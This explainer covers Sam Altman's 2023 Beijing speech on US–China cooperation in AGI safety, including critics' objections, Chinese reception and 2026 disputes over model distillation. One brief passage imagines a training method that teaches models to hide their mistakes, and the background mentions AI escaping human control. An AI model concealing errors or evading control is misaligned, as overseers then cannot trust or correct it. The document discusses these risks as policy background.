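# Sam Altman's 2023 Beijing speech on US–China cooperation on AGI safety

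## What did Altman propose in Beijing in June 2023?

On 10 June 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing. He argued that making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe would take the best researchers from around the world, including those in China, and he asked great powers to cooperate on it despite their rivalry. Zhang Hongjiang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which ran the conference, then questioned him. American critics of China's government called the appeal naive or dangerous, and some people in China doubted that OpenAI meant it.

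### Background

The speech was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human experts in nearly every field of intellectual work. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI more loosely, as systems "generally smarter than humans", and says the company's mission is to make sure they benefit everyone. OpenAI expects AGI to speed up economic growth and scientific discovery, but also sees a serious risk of misuse, accidents and social disruption. AGI safety is the research and rules meant to keep such systems from causing catastrophic harm, including by escaping human control.

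Much of that research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Developers train a modern language model on enormous quantities of text and then adjust it by rewarding the answers people prefer, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. This makes alignment hard, because they cannot be sure how the model will act in situations the training did not cover.

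By June 2023 Altman was the best-known person in the AI industry. He had testified before the US Senate on 16 May, where he favoured a licensing scheme for systems on the way to AGI. Later that month he and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. He was also touring more than 20 countries. He told an audience at SMU in Singapore on 13 June that he was travelling partly to escape the Silicon Valley bubble, according to the university. On the tour's London stop at the end of May, he said that OpenAI could pull out of the European Union if proposed laws there made companies responsible for how people use their systems, according to Zheng's Bloomberg report, *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*.

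Altman spoke when relations between the United States and China over AI were bad. Since October 2022, US export controls had sharply limited sales to China of chip-making tools and the advanced chips that developers need in large numbers to train the biggest models. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and Chinese data and censorship rules had long kept out the services of Google and Facebook.

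### The host and the conference

BAAI is a non-profit research institute supported by China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government. Zheng noted that Microsoft president Brad Smith had named it as one of the three frontrunners in AI innovation. BAAI also builds its own large models, and at the 2023 conference it released a new generation of its WuDao series, including language models that anyone could download. Exchanging research with BAAI therefore meant sharing it with another AI developer that had state backing.

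Zhang Hongjiang, who questioned Altman, was BAAI's founding chairman. According to Bit Wise's *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave* (2024), an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, he joined HP Labs in Silicon Valley in 1995 and returned to China four years later to help set up Microsoft's business there. He became a chief technology officer at Microsoft, founded his own company and in 2017 joined the Beijing investment firm Source Code Capital. He shared at least some of Altman's worries about AI. At a panel in 2024, he asked whether AI developers should put 10 or 15 per cent of their research spending into safety, since the technology might lead to human extinction.

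The annual BAAI conference is nicknamed the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the television show that much of China watches at the lunar new year. More than 200 researchers and practitioners took part in 2023, some online, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023). The foreign speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google and was warning of the dangers of AI; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; Max Tegmark of MIT; and Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta. Chinese universities and companies also sent speakers, including Huawei and iFlytek, both under US sanctions, according to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*.

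The speakers also included Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, who gave a keynote on the opening day, 9 June. Later that year he led China's delegation to Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank, in *Wu Zhaohui, Member of the Party Group and Vice Minister*, its translation of a Chinese report on his speech.

Altman opened the forum on AI safety and alignment, which started at nine on Saturday morning, Beijing time. Longport (2023) billed the talk as his first to a Chinese audience. The North American copy of Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) places the speech on Saturday but is dated 9 June, because it was still Friday evening in the United States.

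### The speech

Altman began by saying that most of the world's attention had gone to current AI problems, which were serious but which he was confident of solving. He focused instead on future systems. He predicted that AGI might surpass human expertise "in nearly every domain" within the next decade and could eventually out-produce some of the largest companies, according to *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. It is unclear how firmly he put this, because Global Times uses "may" while Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023) uses "will", and neither puts the verb inside quotation marks.

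Other speakers at the conference disagreed about the timing. LeCun said AI was "nowhere near reaching human-level intelligence", because systems trained on text lack a model of the physical world and cannot plan. Hinton thought superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he had once believed. Altman could argue for cooperation without settling this, because such systems might arrive within ten years and international rules commonly take at least that long to negotiate.

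Altman then said that AI would create shared wealth and could raise the standard of living for everyone, but that people had to "manage the risk together in order to get there". He acknowledged that great powers "may have their share of differences", but said they had found ways to cooperate on what mattered even in the hardest times.

He cited as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Its inspectors visit civil nuclear sites and account for the uranium and plutonium there, to check that governments are not diverting any of it to weapons. The agency is an attractive model because the United States and the Soviet Union both supported it through most of the Cold War, when they deeply distrusted each other but still had a common interest in inspections. Global Times reported the comparison as an example of how the world had come together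 over nuclear power, and did not report any call in Beijing for a similar agency for AI. The comparison is also imperfect, because inspectors can weigh uranium, whereas a trained AI model is a computer file that its owners can copy or hide.

*Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), a conference report by the technology news site Synced, gives the fullest outline of Altman's two proposals. Altman first proposed that countries write international norms and standards through an inclusive process, creating equal and uniform guardrails for the use of AGI everywhere.

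The press accounts give little of his reasoning, but it can be inferred. A safety rule that binds companies in only one country slows them down and costs them money while their foreign rivals carry on, and risky projects can move to a more lenient country. A global rule avoids both problems. Governments also have more reason to keep a rule they helped write. Tegmark made a related point about incentives that weekend, when he said that both East and West wanted to keep building AI for its benefits, but not so fast that they lost control of it.

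Altman left most of the design open, including which body would write the standards, whether they would legally bind governments and what they would forbid. The reports describe guardrails on the *use* of AGI, so it is unclear whether he also meant its training, the stage at which a dangerous system would first exist. He also did not explain how shared rules would fit with national rules that already differed. In April, China's internet regulator had published draft rules for services like ChatGPT, which looked likely to make the companies running the platforms largely responsible for content. A government that expects AI companies to enforce censorship and one that does not may agree on preventing catastrophe, but they will not easily agree on everything that "guardrails" can cover. Altman was still asking for "shared standards and testing" between the two countries in September 2026, according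 to *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026).

Altman's second proposal was to use international cooperation to build global trust in the safe development of more powerful AI, and to do so "in a verifiable way". Verification matters most here, because a rival has little reason to trust a promise of careful development that it cannot check. A government that suspects the other side of secretly racing ahead has a reason to race too, and evidence that each side can inspect for itself would weaken that reason.

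Altman said he had "no illusions that this will be easy" and that it would need sustained attention from the international community. He did not say who would carry out the inspections, what they would cover (the finished models, the training data or the computing centres), or what would happen if a country failed one.

The technical side was no further along. At the same conference, Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, asked how anyone could validate the properties of AI systems that nobody can explain. Tegmark answered with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its results, neuron by neuron. He described the field as new and moving fast, and hoped that it would one day yield systems guaranteed to be trustworthy. In 2023, an inspector could not have used it to determine whether a large model was safe.

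Altman also suggested a smaller first step, perhaps because the two proposals were so ambitious, and quoted the Chinese proverb "a journey of a thousand miles begins with a single step". He said the international scientific and technical community was a constructive place to begin, and called for mechanisms to increase transparency and share knowledge about technical advances in AGI safety. He said researchers should share what they learned with a wider group while respecting intellectual property rights. He expected this to deepen cooperation and attract more investment in alignment and safety research.

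Such sharing needs no treaty, and a safety finding can help those who receive it while putting the finder at little disadvantage. If one laboratory discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, every other laboratory that hears of it can change its methods, which makes users safer in every country. The condition about intellectual property, though, limits the proposal. Altman did not say who would decide whether a result was a safety finding to publish or a trade secret to keep, and in practice each company would have decided for itself.

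His examples from OpenAI's work show how blurred that line is. He said the company's alignment research aimed to make AI systems helpful and safe assistants, and that it had brought the answers of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, closer to human values. But a model that follows its users' intentions more closely is both safer and a better product. A full account of how OpenAI achieved this would have helped anyone trying to build a competitor to ChatGPT.

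Altman's other, longer-term example was scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems whose work is too complex or too abundant to check unaided. Someone judging a very long computer program written by one model might ask a second model to list the likely errors, and then check only those places. The person still makes the judgement but has much less to read. Something like this becomes necessary if AI surpasses experts in nearly every field, since no human expert could then assess its work alone. It is only a partial solution, because the supervising model may make its own errors or miss the same errors as the model it is checking.

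### The questions from Zhang Hongjiang

The press reports of the conversation give Altman's answers but not the wording of Zhang's questions. The most detailed is rightwaysuccess' *OpenAI CEO calls for global cooperation on AI regulation* (2023), a blog's copy of a Global Times article from the day of the speech. Altman said OpenAI was discussing releasing more open-source models but had no particular model or date in mind. He hoped the company would someday return to robotics, which it had worked on in its early years.

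He also said that OpenAI would try to build a GPT-5 at some point, "but not anytime soon". He had told other audiences much the same. At the Senate hearing in May he said that OpenAI had no plans to start training the model within six months, and at an event in India a few days before the Beijing speech he said that the company was "nowhere close to it", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). This was mildly reassuring for listeners worried about a race, but Altman was only describing OpenAI's plans and did not commit to waiting for anyone.

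Altman made his best-known remarks about China at the end of the session, according to Synced. He said that "China has some of the best AI talent in the world" and that solving alignment for advanced systems was so hard that it "requires the best minds from around the world". He added, "I really hope Chinese AI researchers will make great contributions here."

Synced reports a second reason, separate from the one about talent, that most of the press left out. Altman said that making AI safe involves understanding what users want in different countries and in very different contexts, which calls for input from many places. If alignment also depends on what people in different societies want from an AI system, even the best American team lacks some of the information it needs, however good its engineering. Altman did not say whose preferences should prevail where they conflict, or whether a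 government could speak for its citizens about them.

### Altman's words and the reporters' words

The most widely repeated line about the speech, that "China should play a key role" in shaping the guardrails for AI, was Zheng's own wording at the start of her Bloomberg report, not a quotation from Altman. The report's headline described Altman as calling on China to help shape safety guidelines. The Global Times similarly reported that day that China could play "a significant role". In the remarks that both reports quote, Altman praises Chinese talent and speaks of researchers working together.

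The difference matters because readers of a headline about guardrails will take "China" to mean the Chinese government, and inviting a government to help write the rules goes further than inviting scientists to help solve a technical problem. The paraphrase had some basis, since Altman had spoken of cooperation between great powers, and uniform guardrails in all countries, agreed through an inclusive process, are impossible without Beijing. A fair reading is that his proposals implied a role for China's government, but he directed his praise and hopes at its researchers. Tegmark made the larger claim outright, telling the conference that China had the power to shape the global agenda on AI, including its regulation, and that its voice was "really, really important".

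Some of the other accounts have simpler problems. Synced repeatedly prints "API", an interface through which one program uses another, where Altman said "AGI", so a proposal about the most powerful future systems reads like one about software access. Science and Technology Daily correctly prints "AGI". Synced also misreports the line on Chinese talent as a remark about Chinese "AI systems". The longer Global Times article, published a day after the speech, quotes the passage on building global trust but replaces the words about verification with an ellipsis, so its readers would not learn that Altman had asked for trust that others could check, the most demanding part of his proposal.

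The conservative US news site Hot Air soon went further than Bloomberg's summary. Its article *OpenAI CEO pushes for "global cooperation" with CCP on AI* (2023) repeated the summary, quoted Altman's call for "transparency and knowledge-sharing", and said he had made clear that the sharing would include the Chinese Communist Party.

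## Why did American critics of Beijing object?

American critics objected that Altman was offering to work with a state that uses AI to repress its own people, and that anything Chinese companies and institutes learned would end up serving that state. Geoffrey Cain made this argument most fully in testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 13 June 2023, three days after the speech. The hearing was about AI and human rights generally, but Cain began his written testimony, *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China’s AI Totalitarianism* (2023), with Altman's appeal, which he called "curious and mind-boggling".

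### Cain's testimony

Cain is an investigative journalist and was then a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank. He had reported on Xinjiang, the region of western China that is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. He says China expelled him in December 2017, while he was researching a book on surveillance there. He then spent three years in Turkey tracking down Uyghur defectors from China's Ministry of State Security who had helped set up the surveillance systems.

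The authorities in Xinjiang collect data from police cameras and from face and voice recognition. Cain wrote that this helped them send 1.8 million people, about a tenth of the region's minority population, to camps from 2017 on. The US State Department calls the campaign a genocide. He added that elsewhere in China, software alerts the police when someone unfurls a banner.

Cain then described the conference's speakers from Huawei, a telecoms company, and iFlytek, a maker of speech-recognition software, as "some of the very people who built this monstrosity". He cited a 2020 newspaper report that Huawei had tested software to recognise Uyghurs and alert the police. He did not name the executives or tie any of them personally to such work.

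China's National Intelligence Law and related statutes require people in China to help the state gather intelligence when it asks, and Cain argued that those who don't want to help have no due process to protect them. He used this mainly to argue that apps such as TikTok should split off their American businesses. It also applies to Altman's proposal, because a Chinese researcher's good intentions are a weak safeguard if the security services can demand his results. Cain concluded that Americans who cooperated too eagerly with "state-connected Chinese companies, institutes, and people" would help the Communist Party without meaning to. He also accused the Party of using United Nations bodies to write technology standards in its own interest. On that view, giving it a role in setting AI guardrails would extend its influence well beyond China.

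Cain wanted AI talent to move to America and its allies, and advanced American technology and investment to stay out of China. He wanted the United States to lead in writing global AI standards, and to turn its loose "Chip 4" talks with chip-producing partners into a formal consortium so that China could not bully them one at a time. He also suggested that Congress might require public companies to report on the human-rights risks of their business in China, and might set prison terms for executives who helped develop AI with a Chinese partner if the Party was likely to use it for repression.

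Cain's plan for standards fits poorly with the rest of his argument. He wanted to pursue it through the United Nations and the International Organization for Standardization, and China belongs to both. His model was a 2021 UNESCO agreement on AI ethics that 193 countries, including China, had adopted. Like Altman, he therefore expected to write global rules with China, and the two differed mostly over who should be in charge.

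### The reaction in Congress and the press

Cain seems to have been alone in attacking Altman himself. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, shared Cain's view of China. In *Blackburn Warns Of CCP’s Use Of AI To Abuse Human Rights* (2023), her office's excerpts from the hearing, she described the surveillance of Uyghurs and warned that halting AI development would practically guarantee Chinese leadership. In a floor speech the next day, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she cited Cain and said the United States had to lead in setting standards instead of ceding that role to Xi Jinping. She did not mention Altman in either. *U.S. Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that senators raised privacy, bias and the liability of online platforms, and includes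 no comment from them about Altman.

Conservative news sites took more interest. Fox News' *Artificial general intelligence could be dangerous in the wrong hands* led with Cain's call for prison terms and named Altman among the technology leaders urging closer cooperation with China. NewsBusters' *WHAT?* (2023) appeared on the morning of the hearing. The Hot Air article reprints its opening, so the two are really one piece of criticism. NewsBusters asked why American engineers should work with those from a country that censors the internet, and urged readers to contact OpenAI and demand that Altman stop.

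The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Top American AI Exec Praises China While His Company Reportedly Throttles Access* was a straighter news report. It reported Altman's praise for Chinese talent alongside OpenAI's refusal to serve users in China and his warning to the Senate in May that slowing American industry could let China move faster.

Later in 2023, Blaze Media's *China will always be our biggest threat. AI is making this clear* called it "naive" to expect any mutual benefit from working together on AI. It argued that Chinese and Western civilisations want incompatible things, and cited the Qianlong emperor's rebuff to a British trade envoy in 1793. These articles are good evidence of how the American right received the speech, but they add few facts to Cain's. The argument from civilisation is also too broad, since it would have ruled out the arms control treaties of the Cold War.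 Some hawkish American analysts who worry about AI safety now say the same of China, according to Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*.

The critics combine separate claims about who the Chinese partners are, what they would learn, and whether their government would keep its word.

### Would the partners be complicit in repression?

The US government had already sanctioned Huawei and iFlytek over human rights abuses. But Altman only shared a conference programme with them and did not propose a partnership with either. Excluding such firms is also an ordinary precaution. Academics who work with colleagues in rival countries typically have to check them against sanctions lists and look into their military links, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* A scheme for sharing safety research could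 adopt the same checks, but Altman did not mention any in his speech to a state-backed institute.

Checks of this kind cannot cover what people do later in their careers. Cain's example was Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory opened in Beijing in the late 1990s. Some of the people it trained went on to found or run iFlytek and the face-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, which nobody vetting the laboratory in 1998 could have foreseen. But both sides benefited from the laboratory. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made much deeper neural networks trainable, and Bucknall and colleagues credit it with greatly advancing the field.

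Safety research is more useful for censorship than for police surveillance. A study of why chatbots deceive people does nothing for a face-recognition camera, but alignment gives developers control over what a chatbot says. Cain noted that chatbots could threaten China's censors because they might spread accounts of the Tiananmen Square massacre that nobody could control, though he expected the Party to tame them. The training that teaches a model to refuse help with a weapon can also teach it to refuse questions about 1989, and China's draft rules of April 2023 already required chatbots to follow "socialist core values". The critics could have pressed the link between alignment and censorship much harder than they did. The best reply is that Chinese developers needed such control anyway to operate legally at home, and that the basic technique was already public.

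### Would sharing safety research leak capability?

Cain warned against "handing the keys" to the Party, though Altman had proposed sharing safety findings, not models, chips or code. Cain also attacked the hope that working with China on AI would change its political system and open up democratic debate, but Altman had not given this as a reason to cooperate.

Still, cooperating on safety research can give away capabilities, and how much depends on the kind of research. Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas and asked whether working with a rival on each would advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose other sensitive information or create an opening for sabotage.

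They judged verification research to be among the safer areas, because a method for proving how much computing power a company used to train a model does not help anyone build a better model. However, inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security, and a partner could hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI accident that companies must report, also carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know.

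Joint testing of models is harder to do safely. To find out whether a model could do something dangerous, testers must draw out its best performance, and the methods they use can also make it more capable in ordinary use. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Shared infrastructure is also risky, since computers bought for safety experiments can train other models. The paper bases these assessments on judgement rather than measurement, and does not try to weigh the benefits of each area against its risks.

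By this standard, Altman's two main proposals, common norms and verifiable trust, were among the least risky things he could have asked for. The critics have a better case against his suggested first step, sharing technical advances in alignment. Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on the answers people prefer, as their example of safety work that also improves performance. OpenAI had used this method on GPT-4.

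In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and Americans were safer if Soviet warheads had them. By the same reasoning, the United States could share an AI safety finding with Beijing if doing so revealed nothing sensitive and Americans would be safer if China used it.

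American and Chinese scientists were already working together on AI when Altman called for cooperation. They wrote more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety.

### The distillation accusations

In 2026 the argument about leaks moved to distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. In February OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims of it, according to Lawfare. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese laboratories and its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal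 AI secrets* (2026).

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave far more detail in a joint advisory on 8 September. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. They said distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. They alleged that Moonshot alone had used 18 American models, and that the companies spread their requests over many accounts and intermediaries to avoid detection. The agencies believed China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

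China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Its commerce ministry defended distillation as standard industry behaviour, which is partly right. As CyberScoop points out, AI companies commonly distil models in legitimate work, and the American companies themselves face lawsuits for training on copyrighted material. The agencies objected to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the companies' terms of use.

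The accusations support Cain's view that Chinese companies would take what they could get. They give weaker support to his case against cooperating on safety, because the companies allegedly got these capabilities by querying commercial products, which refusing to share safety research would not have stopped. Kratsios also wrote that distillation lets the copiers remove safeguards from the resulting models, as the Washington Examiner reported in *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). If so, capable models without safeguards are already spreading, and Washington has more reason to want common safety standards, even though it has less reason to trust the companies that would have to follow them.

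Distillation also weakens the chip controls that Cain favoured, since a developer can make up for scarce computing power by borrowing from American models, as Reuters noted in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). But tighter restrictions do seem to hurt Chinese developers. By late November, new US rules on the use of data centres abroad and technical blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying Chinese releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

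Even so, the Trump administration has not gone as far as the hawks would like. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the administration had still not listed any company over distillation by mid-October.

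### Would Beijing keep an agreement?

Altman's request for verifiable trust addressed this worry, though neither Cain nor NewsBusters discussed it. Rivals have built such checks before. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each could check on the others without exposing everything it had.

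Nothing as dependable exists for AI. Bucknall and colleagues say that hardware methods for verifying how computing power is used are at an early stage, and that mathematical proofs of a system's behaviour are inadequate for language models. The critics were therefore right that the United States could not have relied on a Chinese promise in 2023, though the same was true of an American promise to China.

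The distillation affair is weak evidence on this point, because violating a supplier's terms of use is different from violating a treaty. But an agreement on AI would require Beijing to police the companies involved, and if the American agencies are right, it has so far chosen not to.

Cain's worry about standards also has some basis. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards where they exist. Bucknall and colleagues say this gives Chinese actors a justification for imposing telecoms standards that they had largely pushed through themselves. They add that such misuse is the exception and that the main standards bodies still work well. American policy has nonetheless moved closer to Cain's position. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, according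 to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

Others have set a more modest goal. Before the two presidents' September 2026 summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible but was not needed. She told the Associated Press that the leaders only had to acknowledge that AI endangered both countries (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). That would allow officials to talk, but it is much less than the uniform guardrails Altman had asked for.

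American suspicion now extends to track-two dialogues, the talks between academics, former officials and other private experts that come closest to the scientific exchange Altman suggested as a first step. US officials allege that China sends spies to these talks, according to the Economist article *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), which gives no particular case. Yet at one such dialogue, Western and Chinese academics identified verification research as an area where their countries could work together. Western participants can protect themselves by bringing only what they would be content for Beijing to read, but then they cannot speak freely about unpublished failures in their own models, which may be what the Chinese participants most need to hear.

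## How was the speech received in China, and why did some doubt OpenAI?

Global Times reported that the Beijing audience gave Altman "resounding applause" when he appeared on the big screen, and TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations* also mentions widespread cheers. It is hard to find Chinese doubts about OpenAI's sincerity published in June 2023. The grounds for doubt already existed, but most documented Chinese criticism dates from September 2026, when American AI executives called for a slowdown.

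### The welcome

Some of the enthusiasm was for the event itself. Interconnected's *China’s Underestimated AI Convening Power*, a bilingual newsletter article by a former Obama White House official, credited BAAI with an unusual ability to bring rivals together. BAAI had let speakers record their talks in advance, but all of them came in person or spoke live. The audience cheered when Huang Tiejun, BAAI's head, mentioned that LeCun was speaking from France, where it was four in the morning. The applause for Altman probably reflected his fame and the audience's appreciation that he appeared, so it is weak evidence that people believed him.

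Global Times wrote approvingly of the conference and blamed Washington's sanctions and talk of "decoupling" for making cooperation harder. It quoted a Chinese researcher who attended, surnamed Zhang, as saying the gathering confirmed that science has no borders. Wang Peng, a research fellow at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, was more guarded. He told the paper that people in China knew AI regulation was urgent, but that geopolitical tension would make it hard to agree on an international rule and might limit cooperation to certain areas. He also urged "some nations" to give up their "high walls", which put the responsibility on the United States.

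Zhang Hongjiang, who had questioned Altman on stage, defended him in comments to Will Knight of Wired. Zhang took AI safety seriously himself. At the 2024 panel that Bit Wise translated, he said he had been surprised to hear that 95 per cent of research spending on nuclear plant equipment goes into safety. He also wanted every AI model to pass a safety certification before release.

### Closed models

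By 2023 OpenAI kept its best models closed. Customers could use GPT-4 but could not download it or study how it worked. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published that March, omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. When Altman called for transparency three months later, listeners could reasonably have wondered which reason mattered more.

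The Wall Street Journal reported that the audience laughed when Altman said open source could help with safety. People may have been mocking a company called OpenAI for its secrecy, or they may just have enjoyed a famous guest's awkward moment. The laughter was the closest thing to Chinese doubt that day, but it is too ambiguous to be strong evidence.

People disagree about whether open models are safer. A company cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. But Zhang argued at the 2024 panel that outsiders can more easily verify and review an open model. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises China's government, favoured openness in basic research and closed models for commercial products. He thought people who want to misuse a technology will find a way whether or not it is open.

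Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, gave the panel a more cynical account. He said a company's openness depends on its market position. The leader will never open its models, he said, but the third or fourth might do so to gain an advantage. If he is right, OpenAI's secrecy is weak evidence about whether it cares about safety, and Chinese developers' openness doesn't prove that they are acting in the public interest.

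OpenAI's later conduct fits Li's account fairly well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that performed well at a supposedly low cost. Soon afterwards Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness and needed a different open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He added that some colleagues disagreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's highest priority. He also expected OpenAI to have less of a lead than in previous years.

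In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It did not publish their training data, and two days later it launched a stronger model, GPT-5, which it kept closed. Altman had told the Beijing audience, without giving a date, that OpenAI was discussing more open releases, so he did not break a promise. But OpenAI released the models more than two years later, and only after a Chinese competitor had made openness commercially attractive.

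### Restrictions on Chinese users

ChatGPT had set off an AI frenzy in China, Bloomberg noted, even though OpenAI did not offer it there. Gordon (2023) reported in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’* that in mid-January 2023 it was already unavailable in mainland China and Hong Kong, although Chinese users had found ways around the restriction. OpenAI also restricted access in Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria, among other places, but users in Taiwan could use the service, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

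OpenAI gave no reason for excluding Hong Kong. The Daily Caller News Foundation pointed to the territory's national security law, which makes much criticism of the government illegal and could create legal trouble for a chatbot's owner. CNBC, quoted by ETCentric, linked the restrictions to fears about China's influence over the open internet in Hong Kong. Google also restricted its chatbot there.

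In June 2024 OpenAI went further and told developers in China that it would block their access to its API, or programming interface, from 9 July. OpenAI said it did not support access from regions including China, but did not explain why. Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba moved quickly to win the customers it was leaving, according to TIME's *How OpenAI Leaving China Will Reshape the Country’s AI Scene* (2024).

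This is hard to reconcile with Altman's hope that Chinese researchers would make great contributions to alignment. Much safety research consists of testing a model with thousands of prompts to see when it lies or ignores instructions, and a Chinese laboratory could not do that to OpenAI's models without breaking the company's rules. Interconnected noticed the tension at the time but did not treat it as hypocrisy. It suggested that Altman felt the need to appeal to Chinese researchers because good regulation depends on gathering the best technical minds.

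OpenAI had a reasonable defence for staying out of China's consumer market, since the country's draft rules of April 2023 would have required it to enforce political censorship. The later accusations of distillation also gave it a commercial reason to block the API. But it could still have given vetted Chinese safety researchers limited access, which would have been an easy way to show that the invitation was serious.

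### The warning to the Senate

On 16 May 2023, less than four weeks before the speech, Altman warned a US Senate subcommittee that bad AI regulation could slow American companies so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", as the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes him. He then told an audience in Beijing that the world needed China's talent. A Chinese listener who knew of both remarks might have concluded that Altman wanted Chinese help with safety but did not want China to catch up.

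The remarks are compatible, though. At the same hearing Altman favoured licensing for the most powerful systems, so his warning was about how to regulate, not against regulation itself. A company that fears losing ground under national rules has good reason to want international ones, which he called for in Beijing. But in Washington he treated Chinese progress as a danger, and he did not repeat this to his Chinese audience. The Daily Caller News Foundation, an American outlet, drew attention to the contrast, and it would be wrong to present it as a common Chinese complaint at the time.

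### Is safety a pretext for keeping a lead?

The broader suspicion is that American talk of AI safety is a way to stop China catching up. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* says China has long avoided bilateral negotiations with the United States in fields where it thinks it is behind. That caution makes sense for the weaker side, because an agreement to pause development would preserve the existing gap. The article puts China's computing power at about one-seventh of America's.

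The suspicion returned strongly after 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. But Amodei also wanted Washington to stop the sale of powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

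In an editorial, Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb China's development and shut it out of global AI governance, and argued that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely.

Amodei's own essay is the best evidence for the Chinese charge. He wrote that his measures, if done well, would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He also wrote that pacing AI development globally would require China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator, called this contradictory because Amodei was asking for help from the country he proposed to slow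 down.

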